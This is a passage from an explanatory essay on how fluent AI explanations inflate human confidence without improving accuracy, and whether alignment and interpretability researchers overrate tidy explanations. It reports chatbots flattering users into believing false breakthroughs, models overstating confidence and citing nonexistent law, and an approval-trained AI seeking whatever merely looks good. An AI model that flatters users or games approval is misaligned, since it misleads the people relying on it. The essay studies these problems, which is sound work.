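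People overestimated the models' accuracy when the answers came with the models' ordinary explanations. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone used to a more reliable chatbot would have expected too much.

People were also bad at telling which answers were right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with only about 60% for people's confidence. Guessing would give 50%.

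### More words, more confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. For example, when asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. Some people saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", while others saw a line of reasoning or a long paragraph about momentum.

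Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of about nine words. But people were no better at picking out right answers with the long explanations (54%) than with the bare statements (57%). A long defence of a wrong answer should contain more mistakes, though a reader has to know some physics to notice them.

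People responded sensibly to words about certainty, and "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. The researchers therefore went back to their existing data, rather than running a new trial, and looked only at the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help people choose better answers themselves, because those who rightly doubted the model seldom knew what to answer instead.

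### Newer models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test with DeepSeek-R1. They showed high-school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with the model's answers, and paid them for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Half of the answers were wrong by design. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

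| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The full reasoning therefore did help, although the researchers conclude that both it and the one-sided argument persuade people without informing them. They recommend showing arguments for and against, which had the best balance between accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. But each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted with this format could easily be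 due to chance.

The paper has better evidence that people rely on a feeling of understanding. When people said the full reasoning had helped them see how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they said it hadn't. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers in the first group were right and 44% in the second, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The feeling of understanding was therefore a weak sign that an answer was right, but it had a large influence on whether people accepted it. The 87% doesn't prove that they were overconfident, because accepting an answer with a 55% chance of being right is still the better bet when a bonus depends on the choice.

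Two other experiments from 2026 measured confidence directly. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, the Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right or wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, people solved about 46% of the puzzles without the assistant, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed over 90% of its correct advice and about 80% of its incorrect advice.

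Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people became more confident when they used an AI assistant, even though it was wrong about half the time. A small rise in confidence would have been reasonable, since people's accuracy with an assistant that is wrong that often averages 51%, five points higher than when they work alone. But people also became more confident after following the assistant's wrong answers.

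*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used questions chosen so that the AI would get them wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that without AI, people said "I don't know" 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 3% and 9%, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for accuracy raised the figures only to 8% and 16%. The results show that many people who would have admitted ignorance stopped doing so once they saw an answer, but they don't measure how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, where it is often right.

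### Forty-three ideas put to work

Unlike a puzzle, a research idea has no answer key, so it has to be tried. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. People had written 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. Expert reviewers had already rated the ideas without knowing who or what had produced them.

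The team then randomly assigned the ideas to 43 experienced researchers. Each researcher carried out one idea, spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. A new group of 58 reviewers, again without knowing the source, rated the finished projects from 1 to 10.

| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
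|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Human, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores then fell by between one and two points. The human ideas' scores hardly changed except for the overall score, which fell by 0.63, so reviewers were probably somewhat harsher on finished projects in general.

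This directly tests whether an idea stays appealing once there are results, because it compares ratings of the same idea before and after somebody tried it. When the physicists and writers rated their own diary ideas six months later, only their mood may have changed. Here, reviewers had experimental results to go on, and the ideas were not their own. Ratings before the work were mostly poor predictors of ratings afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed more exciting at first tended to seem less exciting at the end.

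The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before there were results, they often assumed that a method would work and rated how good it would be if it did. One AI idea proposed asking native speakers of several languages to rate a model's output, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the output by hand. Researchers replaced a proposed human study in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

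The drop in novelty ratings is odd, since running an experiment barely changes how new an idea is. The first reviewers' enthusiasm may have raised all their ratings, or disappointing results may have lowered all the later ones.

After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects the difference could be chance. People also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. The study doesn't show that polished writing caused the good first impression, because a plan to recruit native speakers is attractive however it is written. It also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, whose ideas might hold up better.

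### Breakthroughs with a chatbot

Si's reviewers eventually saw results, but someone who develops a theory alone with a chatbot may get only the chatbot's opinion of it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, September 2025), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, offers advice to people in this position. eggsyntax says that a growing number of people wrongly believe they have made an important discovery with a chatbot's help.

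*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* links to a New York Times report of one such case, and to submissions that LessWrong's moderators had rejected as likely products of an "LLM sycophancy trap", in which a chatbot keeps agreeing with a mistaken user. In the comments, the author describes seeing theories that add quantities with completely different units.

One commenter read the post while absorbed in an AI-assisted project and noticed an "eerie overlap" with its list of warning signs. The commenter felt "crushed and humiliated", but half decided that the warning didn't apply, because the AI had only helped to organize the reasoning. Experts didn't reply to the commenter's messages. The commenter kept working and eventually decided to write something for peer review, so that somebody would have to evaluate it. It's unclear from the account whether the idea was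 wrong.

These reports show that some people have become convinced of worthless theories while a chatbot encouraged them, but not how common this is. Moderators see the theories that people submit, but not the ones that users dropped after an hour or the sound work that went to a journal, and nobody has counted how many people develop theories with chatbots. Amateurs also had grand theories long before chatbots, so some of these people might have believed theirs anyway.

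The post lists circumstances that should make a person suspicious. The conversation has been long, the user has never published in the field, and the chatbot praises the user as well as the idea. It may even have said that the user's doubts show the idea is valid. The author then recommends three steps:

1. Give a written account of the idea to a different model that has no memory of earlier conversations, without saying whose idea it is. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and don't take any criticism back to the first chatbot, which may explain it away.
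2. State a specific hypothesis, publicly record what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible and politely ask for feedback.

A commenter objected that the second step sets an unrealistic standard, because plenty of good science explains existing observations without a new experiment. The author largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse. The post says that a chatbot's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea, but the commenter with the AI-assisted project thought the advice could still discourage people with sensible ideas. That risk has grown since 2025, because models have become much better at research and discoveries made with them are less surprising.

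### "It looks legitimate until you read it carefully"

People who know a field well can separate good writing from good reasoning, though it takes some effort. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, November 2025) tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates decide a case and draft the judgment, and the official examiners marked the models' attempts.

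GPT-4.1 scored 7 out of 10 for style and language but only 30 out of 90 for substance. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7 and 23, and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 3 and 5. All three got 0 out of 30 for their use of the law because they cited provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist. None of the models reached the pass mark of 50 out of 100.

The paper says the models did "exceptionally well" on style, but this overstates a score of 7 out of 10, and the examiners found the models' legal vocabulary limited. Still, the judgments were polished enough that the examiners' first impression was that they were legally sound. One examiner said GPT-4.1's attempt "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave the three attempts between 85 and 90 points even though it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

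The examiners saw only one judgment from each model and seem to have known they were reading AI text, which may have made them more wary. The marking scheme probably helped too, because it required separate marks for style and for use of the law, so one general impression couldn't decide both.

### Trusting too little

Readers can also make mistakes by rejecting correct answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no explanation rejected about 40% of the correct answers. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people overrode the model 18% of the time. They were right in 33% of those cases and the model was right in 39%, so overriding it lowered their overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

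In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people solved 71% of puzzles when the assistant was right, 31% when it was wrong and 46% without it. As a rough guide, people with those success rates would do better on average with the assistant if it were right more than about 38% of the time. Much of the "surrender" in that experiment would be a sensible policy with a reliable model.

Explanations can also raise confidence and accuracy together. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a small test in which 20 people answered 12 questions about how far something could be trusted. Explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

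AI help can improve people's performance and still leave them overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies in which people solved logic problems from a law-school admissions test. In the first, those with AI help scored about three points above a standard baseline, but people in the studies overestimated their scores by about four points. People often overrate themselves without AI too. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a research survey, cites evidence that AI tools can reduce this overconfidence, though they sometimes make people's judgements of their own performance less precise.

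Models that state their confidence tend to overstate it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were on average 88% confident and 79% accurate. Readers who refused to believe them would reject many correct answers. Subtracting nine points from the models' stated confidence would make it about right on average. But the models' overconfidence grew with the difficulty of the question, so that discount would be too small on hard questions, where readers are least able to check the answer.

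## Do alignment researchers favour elegant theories and tidy explanations?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. Much of their work concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so they often have to judge a theory long before anyone can test it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model, whose workings were learned in training rather than designed. They usually produce explanations, such as the claim that one part of a model detects questions about songs.

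There doesn't seem to be a survey or experiment that measures whether alignment researchers overrate elegant ideas, although one may exist. The evidence is indirect and consists of researchers' complaints about their own field and experiments that show how easily a tidy explanation can appear where it shouldn't.

### What good work is supposed to look like

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former academic physicist, thinks researchers have an intuitive sense of what finished work is "supposed" to look like. Byrnes calls this an aesthetic. An elegant theory is one of the examples, but the complaint is mostly about novelty, fashionable topics and visible effort. People who share an aesthetic rarely notice it because they simply see it as what good work is.

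In 2018, Abram Demski explained an idea about AI alignment in a couple of sentences of a blog post. A few months later, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a 36-page paper, with simulated worlds and causal diagrams, that Byrnes thinks made basically the same point. Byrnes grants that the extra pages added something, but says no journal would have accepted the short version, because it looked too simple. In this case the aesthetic favoured the long version of a simple idea over the elegant one.

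Byrnes also describes writing, as a student, a careful derivation and a free program for calculating how light bounces around thin films. The physics was more than a century old, but the published explanations had typos and the existing programs had bugs. Byrnes didn't mention this work in the dissertation, although it probably helped solar-cell research more than the official projects did. A taste for novelty can waste researchers' time without making them believe anything false.

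Byrnes calls the essay a "not-terribly-informed rant". In it, he suggested that a 22-page paper on AI would have made a nice little blog post. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a blog post wouldn't have been much shorter than the main paper, and Byrnes apologized.

The essay suggests that researchers can examine themselves by listing the important problems in their field, then the problems that would most impress their colleagues, and being a little suspicious if the lists are nearly the same. But colleagues in a healthy field would admire people who solve important problems, so similar lists are only weak evidence that something is wrong.

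### Suggestive names

In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argues that terms such as "reward" and "optimal" carry connotations that nobody has justified. The complaint is an old one in AI, and Turner quotes a memo that criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". *Danger of suggestive terminology*, a later version of the essay, includes the memo's joke that people working on "mechanical translation" might have kept their government money if they had called it "word-by-word text manipulation".

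The word "reward" can make a conclusion about AI sound more obvious than it is. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, a program scores the results, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the score a reward. Because people and dogs want rewards, it sounds obvious that the model will want reward too, and may try to seize control of whatever supplies it. If we replace "reward" with "the number that determined how the model was adjusted", it is less clear why the model would want it. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs an argument that doesn't rely on the everyday meaning of "reward".

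Turner goes further and says that much of the argument for expecting AI accidents rests on "subtle word games". Other researchers replied that people in the field broadly agree the terms are suggestive, and that those who work with real models learn to ignore the connotations. One said a well-known argument that relies on "reward" would hold just as well with a neutral phrase instead. Another had met many confused newcomers but found the confusion much less common among senior researchers.

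Impressions of one's colleagues are weak evidence, and the person who offered the last one expected Turner to disagree. Substituting another word for a suggestive one is more useful, because anyone can try it on a particular argument. A suggestive word might make an argument misleading, but to show that it does, a critic has to find a step that fails without the word. Turner's later version keeps the warning but ends more mildly, with a call to do better.

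### The search for true names

The most ambitious defence of elegance in alignment comes from the researcher John Wentworth. *Why Agent Foundations?* explains why Wentworth and others work on questions that can sound like odd philosophy, such as what it means for a part of the world to optimize something. The argument begins with the danger of judging things by their appeal. *Don't want Goodhart?* quotes Wentworth as saying that things which look good to people usually are good, until somebody tries very hard to make them look good. The result is "instagram food", such as a burger that is arranged like a bouquet but is awkward to eat and tastes mediocre.

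This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. A powerful AI trained to win human approval would search for whatever looks good, possibly far more thoroughly than any chef. Wentworth proposes looking for "true names", mathematical formulations of concepts that are exact enough to hold up however hard someone optimizes for them.

Correlation can miss a leak of information. Suppose a device holds a secret number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and an eavesdropper can measure its square. The correlation between the secret and the measurement is zero, so an engineer who checked only the correlation would find no leak. But a measurement of 0 reveals the secret, and a measurement of 1 shows that the secret isn't 0.

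Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another through any kind of relationship. Here it is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the number. If it were zero, no calculation on the measurement could help the eavesdropper. Zero correlation is reassuring only if nobody is looking for other ways to extract the information.

Given this definition, one way to test whether a formula is a true name is to search for cases where it gives the wrong verdict. A reader who mostly agrees with Wentworth doubts that precision is the right criterion, because a precise definition may lack generality. This reader thinks that holding up under optimization is a better criterion, but that it is a consequence of having the right concept rather than what makes the concept right.

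Another test is to try the idea on a real case. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth describes an idea that failed this test. Some well-known theorems seem to imply that if nobody can exploit a system through a series of trades, it must be maximizing a single measure of value, its expected utility. Wentworth applied this to a financial market, whose behaviour would be much simpler to predict if it had a single utility function. But he came across a result in economics showing that even an ideal market, from which nobody can extract free money, needn't have a single utility function.

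A couple choosing a flat can show how this happens. Ann and Ben each rate flat A at 5 and flat C at 6, but Ann rates flat B at 9 and Ben rates it at 2. They swap one flat for another only if neither objects, so they would refuse to swap A for B or B for A. If that meant the two flats were equally good to them, they would be as willing to swap B for C as A for C. But Ann would object to swapping B for C, so no single scale of value fits their choices. Yet nobody can exploit the couple, because they never accept a swap that makes either of them worse off. The theorems assume that a system can compare any two options, but the couple can't rank A against B.

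Wentworth recommends a similar habit in reply to Turner. When someone makes an argument about "optimization", a listener can ask for a typical example and check each step of the argument against it. This is often easier than defining the word, and it catches arguments that sound right only in general terms.

Elegance doesn't help a theory pass any of these tests. The tests also don't settle whether alignment needs a perfect formula. In the discussion of *Why Agent Foundations?*, one reader considers the objection that every real device is imprecise, so no measure will ever match the world exactly. The reader answers that the plan is to build systems that are on our side and will help correct the remaining errors, not to contain a hostile AI with a flawless formula.

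### Real solutions and fake ones

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects much less elegance inside AI systems. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argues that most complicated systems look well designed only from a distance. A bureaucracy seems competent until you learn about the office politics, and a program seems to run smoothly until you read the code and find decades of hacks. Soares thinks it is wise to be horrified before seeing the details, but acknowledges in a footnote that an unknown system might turn out to be simple and well designed.

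Wentworth's view of how systems look as people learn more about them is nearly the opposite of Soares's. Wentworth used to regard biology as inherently messy but now thinks that was completely wrong. Even something with a simple true name looks messy to people who haven't found the name yet, so a messy appearance is little evidence that the underlying system is messy. Soares's examples looked worse on closer inspection and Wentworth's looked better, but neither researcher has counted how often each happens.

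Soares worries about the people who have to choose between proposals. One team reports that its AI rarely says anything offensive, another that its AI has passed a test for deception, and a third that its AI seems submissive. Each report is easy to grasp and sounds like progress. Soares thinks the correct answer is that nobody understands these systems well enough to go ahead, but that is much harder for a regulator to keep saying, especially if they can't identify what knowledge is missing.

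Soares writes that researchers could give better evidence of understanding by handwriting small programs that do things that previously required trained networks, or by predicting a model's strange failures before anyone observes them. Even then, a theory could fail the first time someone relied on it in new conditions. Newton's mechanics was concise and very successful, but using it to navigate a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light would lead to errors.

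A critical comment on the essay uses the Wright brothers to argue that people also learn by building. The brothers started from the published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong and made their own measurements. Once they had gliders good enough to practise on, they quickly solved steering. On this view, researchers find out which solutions are real by working with increasingly capable systems. That is less comforting if the first serious failure would be too large to learn from, as Soares fears.

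### One neuron, three meanings

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over theorists because the model they want to explain already exists. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, an early Google language model that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and called each position in the list a neuron. To find out what a neuron does, researchers often run thousands of sentences through the model and read the ones that give that neuron its highest values.

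Neuron 221 seemed to respond to something different in each collection of text the team used. Among sentences from the website Quora, those that activated it most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from a collection of novels had characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who looked at only one collection would have had a neat explanation and no obvious reason to doubt it.

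The team then read sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron. Others were the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 numbers), and the rest were sentences picked at random. Two people read each set.

| Sentences chosen by | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
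| A random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns just as often, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a meaning of its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this kind of research. They also note that the original paper gives no confidence intervals, but the figures are so close to each other and so far from 14% that the main result is hard to attribute to luck.

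The patterns the readers saw were mostly real. BERT gives similar numbers to similar sentences, so the ten sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to have something in common. But it is a mistake to assume that the neuron stands for whatever those sentences share and will respond to it everywhere.

The readers may have imagined some of the patterns. They reported a pattern in about a third of their readings of randomly chosen sets (19 of 58), though some of those sets may have shared a topic by chance. One reader averaged 1.6 patterns per set, while two others averaged fewer than 0.6. Because the readers were the researchers themselves and didn't know which sets had been chosen at random, this is the closest thing here to an experiment on interpretability researchers. But it didn't test whether they preferred tidy patterns to untidy ones.

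The same paper found some meanings that did carry over. In only about 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, in sentences that activated the neuron more strongly, and the trend ran the same way in all four collections the team studied. Such a consistent trend would almost never happen by chance.

### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for such confusing neurons is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing many. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to untangle them. It learns a long list of directions, each of which should stand for one concept, and rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum:

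internal numbers ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training pushes the sum to be accurate while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. In one typical setup, the list has 73,728 directions and the sum uses about 160 of them at a time. Researchers call these directions features, and many seem to have neat meanings, such as legal terms or DNA sequences. The idea is elegant because it could turn an unreadable list of numbers into a short list of concepts.

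*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this success depends on what the autoencoder learns. It compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that were restricted in what they could learn. In the first, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, they could change but had to stay near those values. In the third, the part that decides when each feature is active stayed random, apart from an adjustable threshold.

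To measure interpretability, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and asked it to describe the feature briefly. Another copy of the model then used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did, so random guesses would score about 0.5. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90, and the version that had to stay near its random start scored 0.87.

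That near-tie may be less damaging than it sounds, because the second version could have learned a good deal about real features. Each of its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is more than "near" suggests. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost always about 90 degrees from any given feature, so a turn of 37 degrees could bring it to within about 53 degrees, far closer than expected by chance. The versions with fully random parts are therefore a stricter comparison.

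| Version | Reconstruction | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random activation | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different autoencoder designs. Reconstruction measures how accurately the sum matches the model's internal numbers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average. In the editing test, researchers try to change one fact without disturbing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. Fully random parts clearly lowered both scores, but they made less difference when researchers used a single feature to detect a concept. On that task, the version with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one, perhaps because some of its tens of thousands of features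 were bound to match each concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Some features were far more common than others. All four designs reconstructed the data fairly well, with a score of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered 3 of the 3,200.

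The figure of 7 to 9% is less bad than it sounds, because most of the features the designs found were among the most common. In this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An autoencoder that finds only the most common features could still describe much of what a model does in ordinary use. That may not be enough for safety, since a feature for deceiving the user could be very rare.

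Even a feature with a good description can have a strange gap. Shi and colleagues describe one that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short". Another feature, specific to that word, responded instead. Training penalizes activity, so using one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using two. A list of the first feature's strongest examples would look tidy and would not show the exception.

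### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a huge number of spots without correcting for how many it tested. If each of 10,000 spots has a one in 1,000 chance of looking active by accident, about ten will.

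*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Its version of the salmon is a network that has learned nothing because its weights, or internal numbers, are random. Many popular methods produce plausible explanations of such networks. In one demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomized copy of BERT. Some of the copy's internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity, also predicted this better than chance.

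A probe can succeed on a random network because the network scrambles its input without destroying it. If a review contains "wonderful", some trace of the word remains, and the probe can learn that this trace goes with positive reviews, even though the network hasn't computed that the review is positive. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case in which a probe on a randomized chess model scored 0.89 at telling whether a player still had the right to castle, partly because that depends on how many moves the game has lasted.

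The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to a randomized copy of the model and check whether it gives clearly better results on the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar. The paper distinguishes three problems: errors due to chance or small samples, cases where even the best available explanation fits badly, and claims about something the researcher didn't measure, as when a probe finds information in a model and the researcher concludes that the model uses it.

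Several incompatible explanations may fit the same results equally well. For instance, a network may have two routes to the same answer, each sufficient alone. A researcher who disables one and sees the same answer might wrongly conclude that the route does nothing. Repeating the experiment on more examples won't help. The researcher has to run a different experiment, such as disabling both routes.

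Interpretability methods do sometimes pass these tests. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders recovered far more of the board state from a trained chess model than from a randomized one. They also cite an experiment on how GPT-2, another early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In it, autoencoders with random directions were much worse than trained ones at controlling which name the model gave. In both cases, researchers knew in some detail what a right answer would look like, which they rarely do for a feature like "words expressing kindness".

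### Aesthetic bias or weak metrics?

Much of the problem has little to do with anyone's taste. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored the descriptions in the autoencoder test, so the near-tie doesn't depend on researchers finding them appealing. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that a metric can itself fail to distinguish a correct explanation from one that is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and cats but not to bears, monkeys or flamingos. A common way to check an explanation is to ask only whether it fits the pictures that activate the neuron most. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all of those pictures, so both get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics on explanations they had deliberately made too broad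 or too narrow, and only five reliably gave the altered explanations lower scores.

Shi and colleagues describe an audit that used an artificial "oracle", which contained a quarter of the true features and reported their strengths exactly. One popular metric ranked the oracle below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. A metric that penalizes correct answers can mislead researchers even if they have no preference for elegance.

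Metrics alone are harder to blame when people judge by looking. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) drew the maps that researchers use to see which words a model connects with one another. After they shuffled the model's word representations, the maps still looked linguistically meaningful. They describe the methods they tried as intuitively compelling but lacking in rigour.

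Their other main result is weaker than they make it sound, which suggests that critics of tidy explanations can also be too fond of a neat conclusion. They trained a program to predict facts about things, such as whether something is an animal, from a model's representations of words. They say it did nearly as well when they shuffled the facts, but in their own table the score on one set of facts fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so most of the success on that set depended on the real facts.

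The choice of metric may still reflect a preference for tidy explanations. Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2021 that the top examples can mislead, yet in 2025 Oikarinen and colleagues described showing them to people as perhaps the most common way to evaluate explanations. Researchers may like the method because it produces satisfying descriptions, but it is also quick, since someone has to read only a handful of examples. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain more generally that work on mechanisms inside models mostly describes a finished model and rarely predicts what another model will do. They still list simplicity, alongside accurate predictions, among the marks of a good theory.

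Researchers' continued interest in autoencoders is similarly ambiguous. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues report, prompting a model to write about a concept scored 0.894 out of 2, while steering it with autoencoder features scored 0.165. A later study got much better results by choosing the features more carefully, but they remained below prompting. Researchers might keep using autoencoders because they find the idea beautiful, but they also have a practical reason to do so. Autoencoders can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas prompting requires a person to name a concept first. Shi and colleagues note, however, that the studies they compare didn't measure how useful this ability is.

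Defenders also dispute what counts as an illusion. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) argued that changing a model's activity along a particular direction can change its answer by activating a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that the direction was part of the normal route. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger et al., 2024) answered that if this counts as an illusion, so would some intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributed the examples that Makelov's team found in practice to how the team had trained and evaluated its method, but credited the paper with moving the field forward.

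Weak metrics are enough to explain most of these failures, but they would also make it easier for an aesthetic bias to influence conclusions. When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, a researcher has to choose which one to publish on other grounds, and tidiness is an obvious candidate. An experiment could test this by giving researchers pairs of equally supported explanations, one neat and one awkward, and asking which they believe. It could also record how often they ask to see the result for a randomized network before accepting each one. If they asked less often about the neat explanations, that would be direct evidence of the bias.

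## Which checks catch an appealing error?

The easiest check is to know that neat answers can mislead. In *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) tested how much this helps, using anagrams that trick people into seeing a wrong word, such as "gardener" in the letters of ENDANGER. In a preregistered experiment with 255 people, some got no warning, some a simple warning, and others a detailed explanation of how the task would deceive them. The simple warning didn't reduce false insights, and the detailed explanation reduced them only a little.

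A researcher who has read that beautiful theories can be wrong has received roughly the equivalent of the simple warning. Most people never get the detailed explanation, because nobody can usually say in advance how an error will mislead them. Still, a warning may help more when people can act on it. In the earlier anagram experiments by Grimmer and colleagues, the letters vanished before people typed their answers, so even a suspicious person had nothing to check.

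Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found that warning people that some claims would be false reduced the effect of repetition if the warning came before they first saw the claims. A warning given only when they judged the claims had no detectable effect.

### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tried a more specific instruction. Lord and Lepper had already worked on the death penalty experiment, in which students rated a study more highly when they agreed with its result. The 1984 paper proposed that people make such errors because they don't consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs.

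Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 people, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite, or giving them material that made opposite possibilities more noticeable, corrected their judgements more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

Most people think they are already being fair, but they can answer the question "Would I trust this method if it had found the opposite?"

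Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a similar exercise reduces anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that someone has just mentioned. For example, buyers tend to value a car more highly if the seller suggests £5,000 than if the seller suggests £3,000. When experts in a real-world setting listed arguments against the suggested number, it influenced them less.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In a 2023 experiment with a control group, neither considering the opposite nor learning about the bias significantly reduced people's tendency to rate evidence by whether they liked its conclusion. It's also unclear how to apply the method to an elegant theory, which may have no single opposite. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is to ask what the clumsiest plausible rival would predict, and whether the existing evidence rules that rival out.

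### Asking about truth at the start

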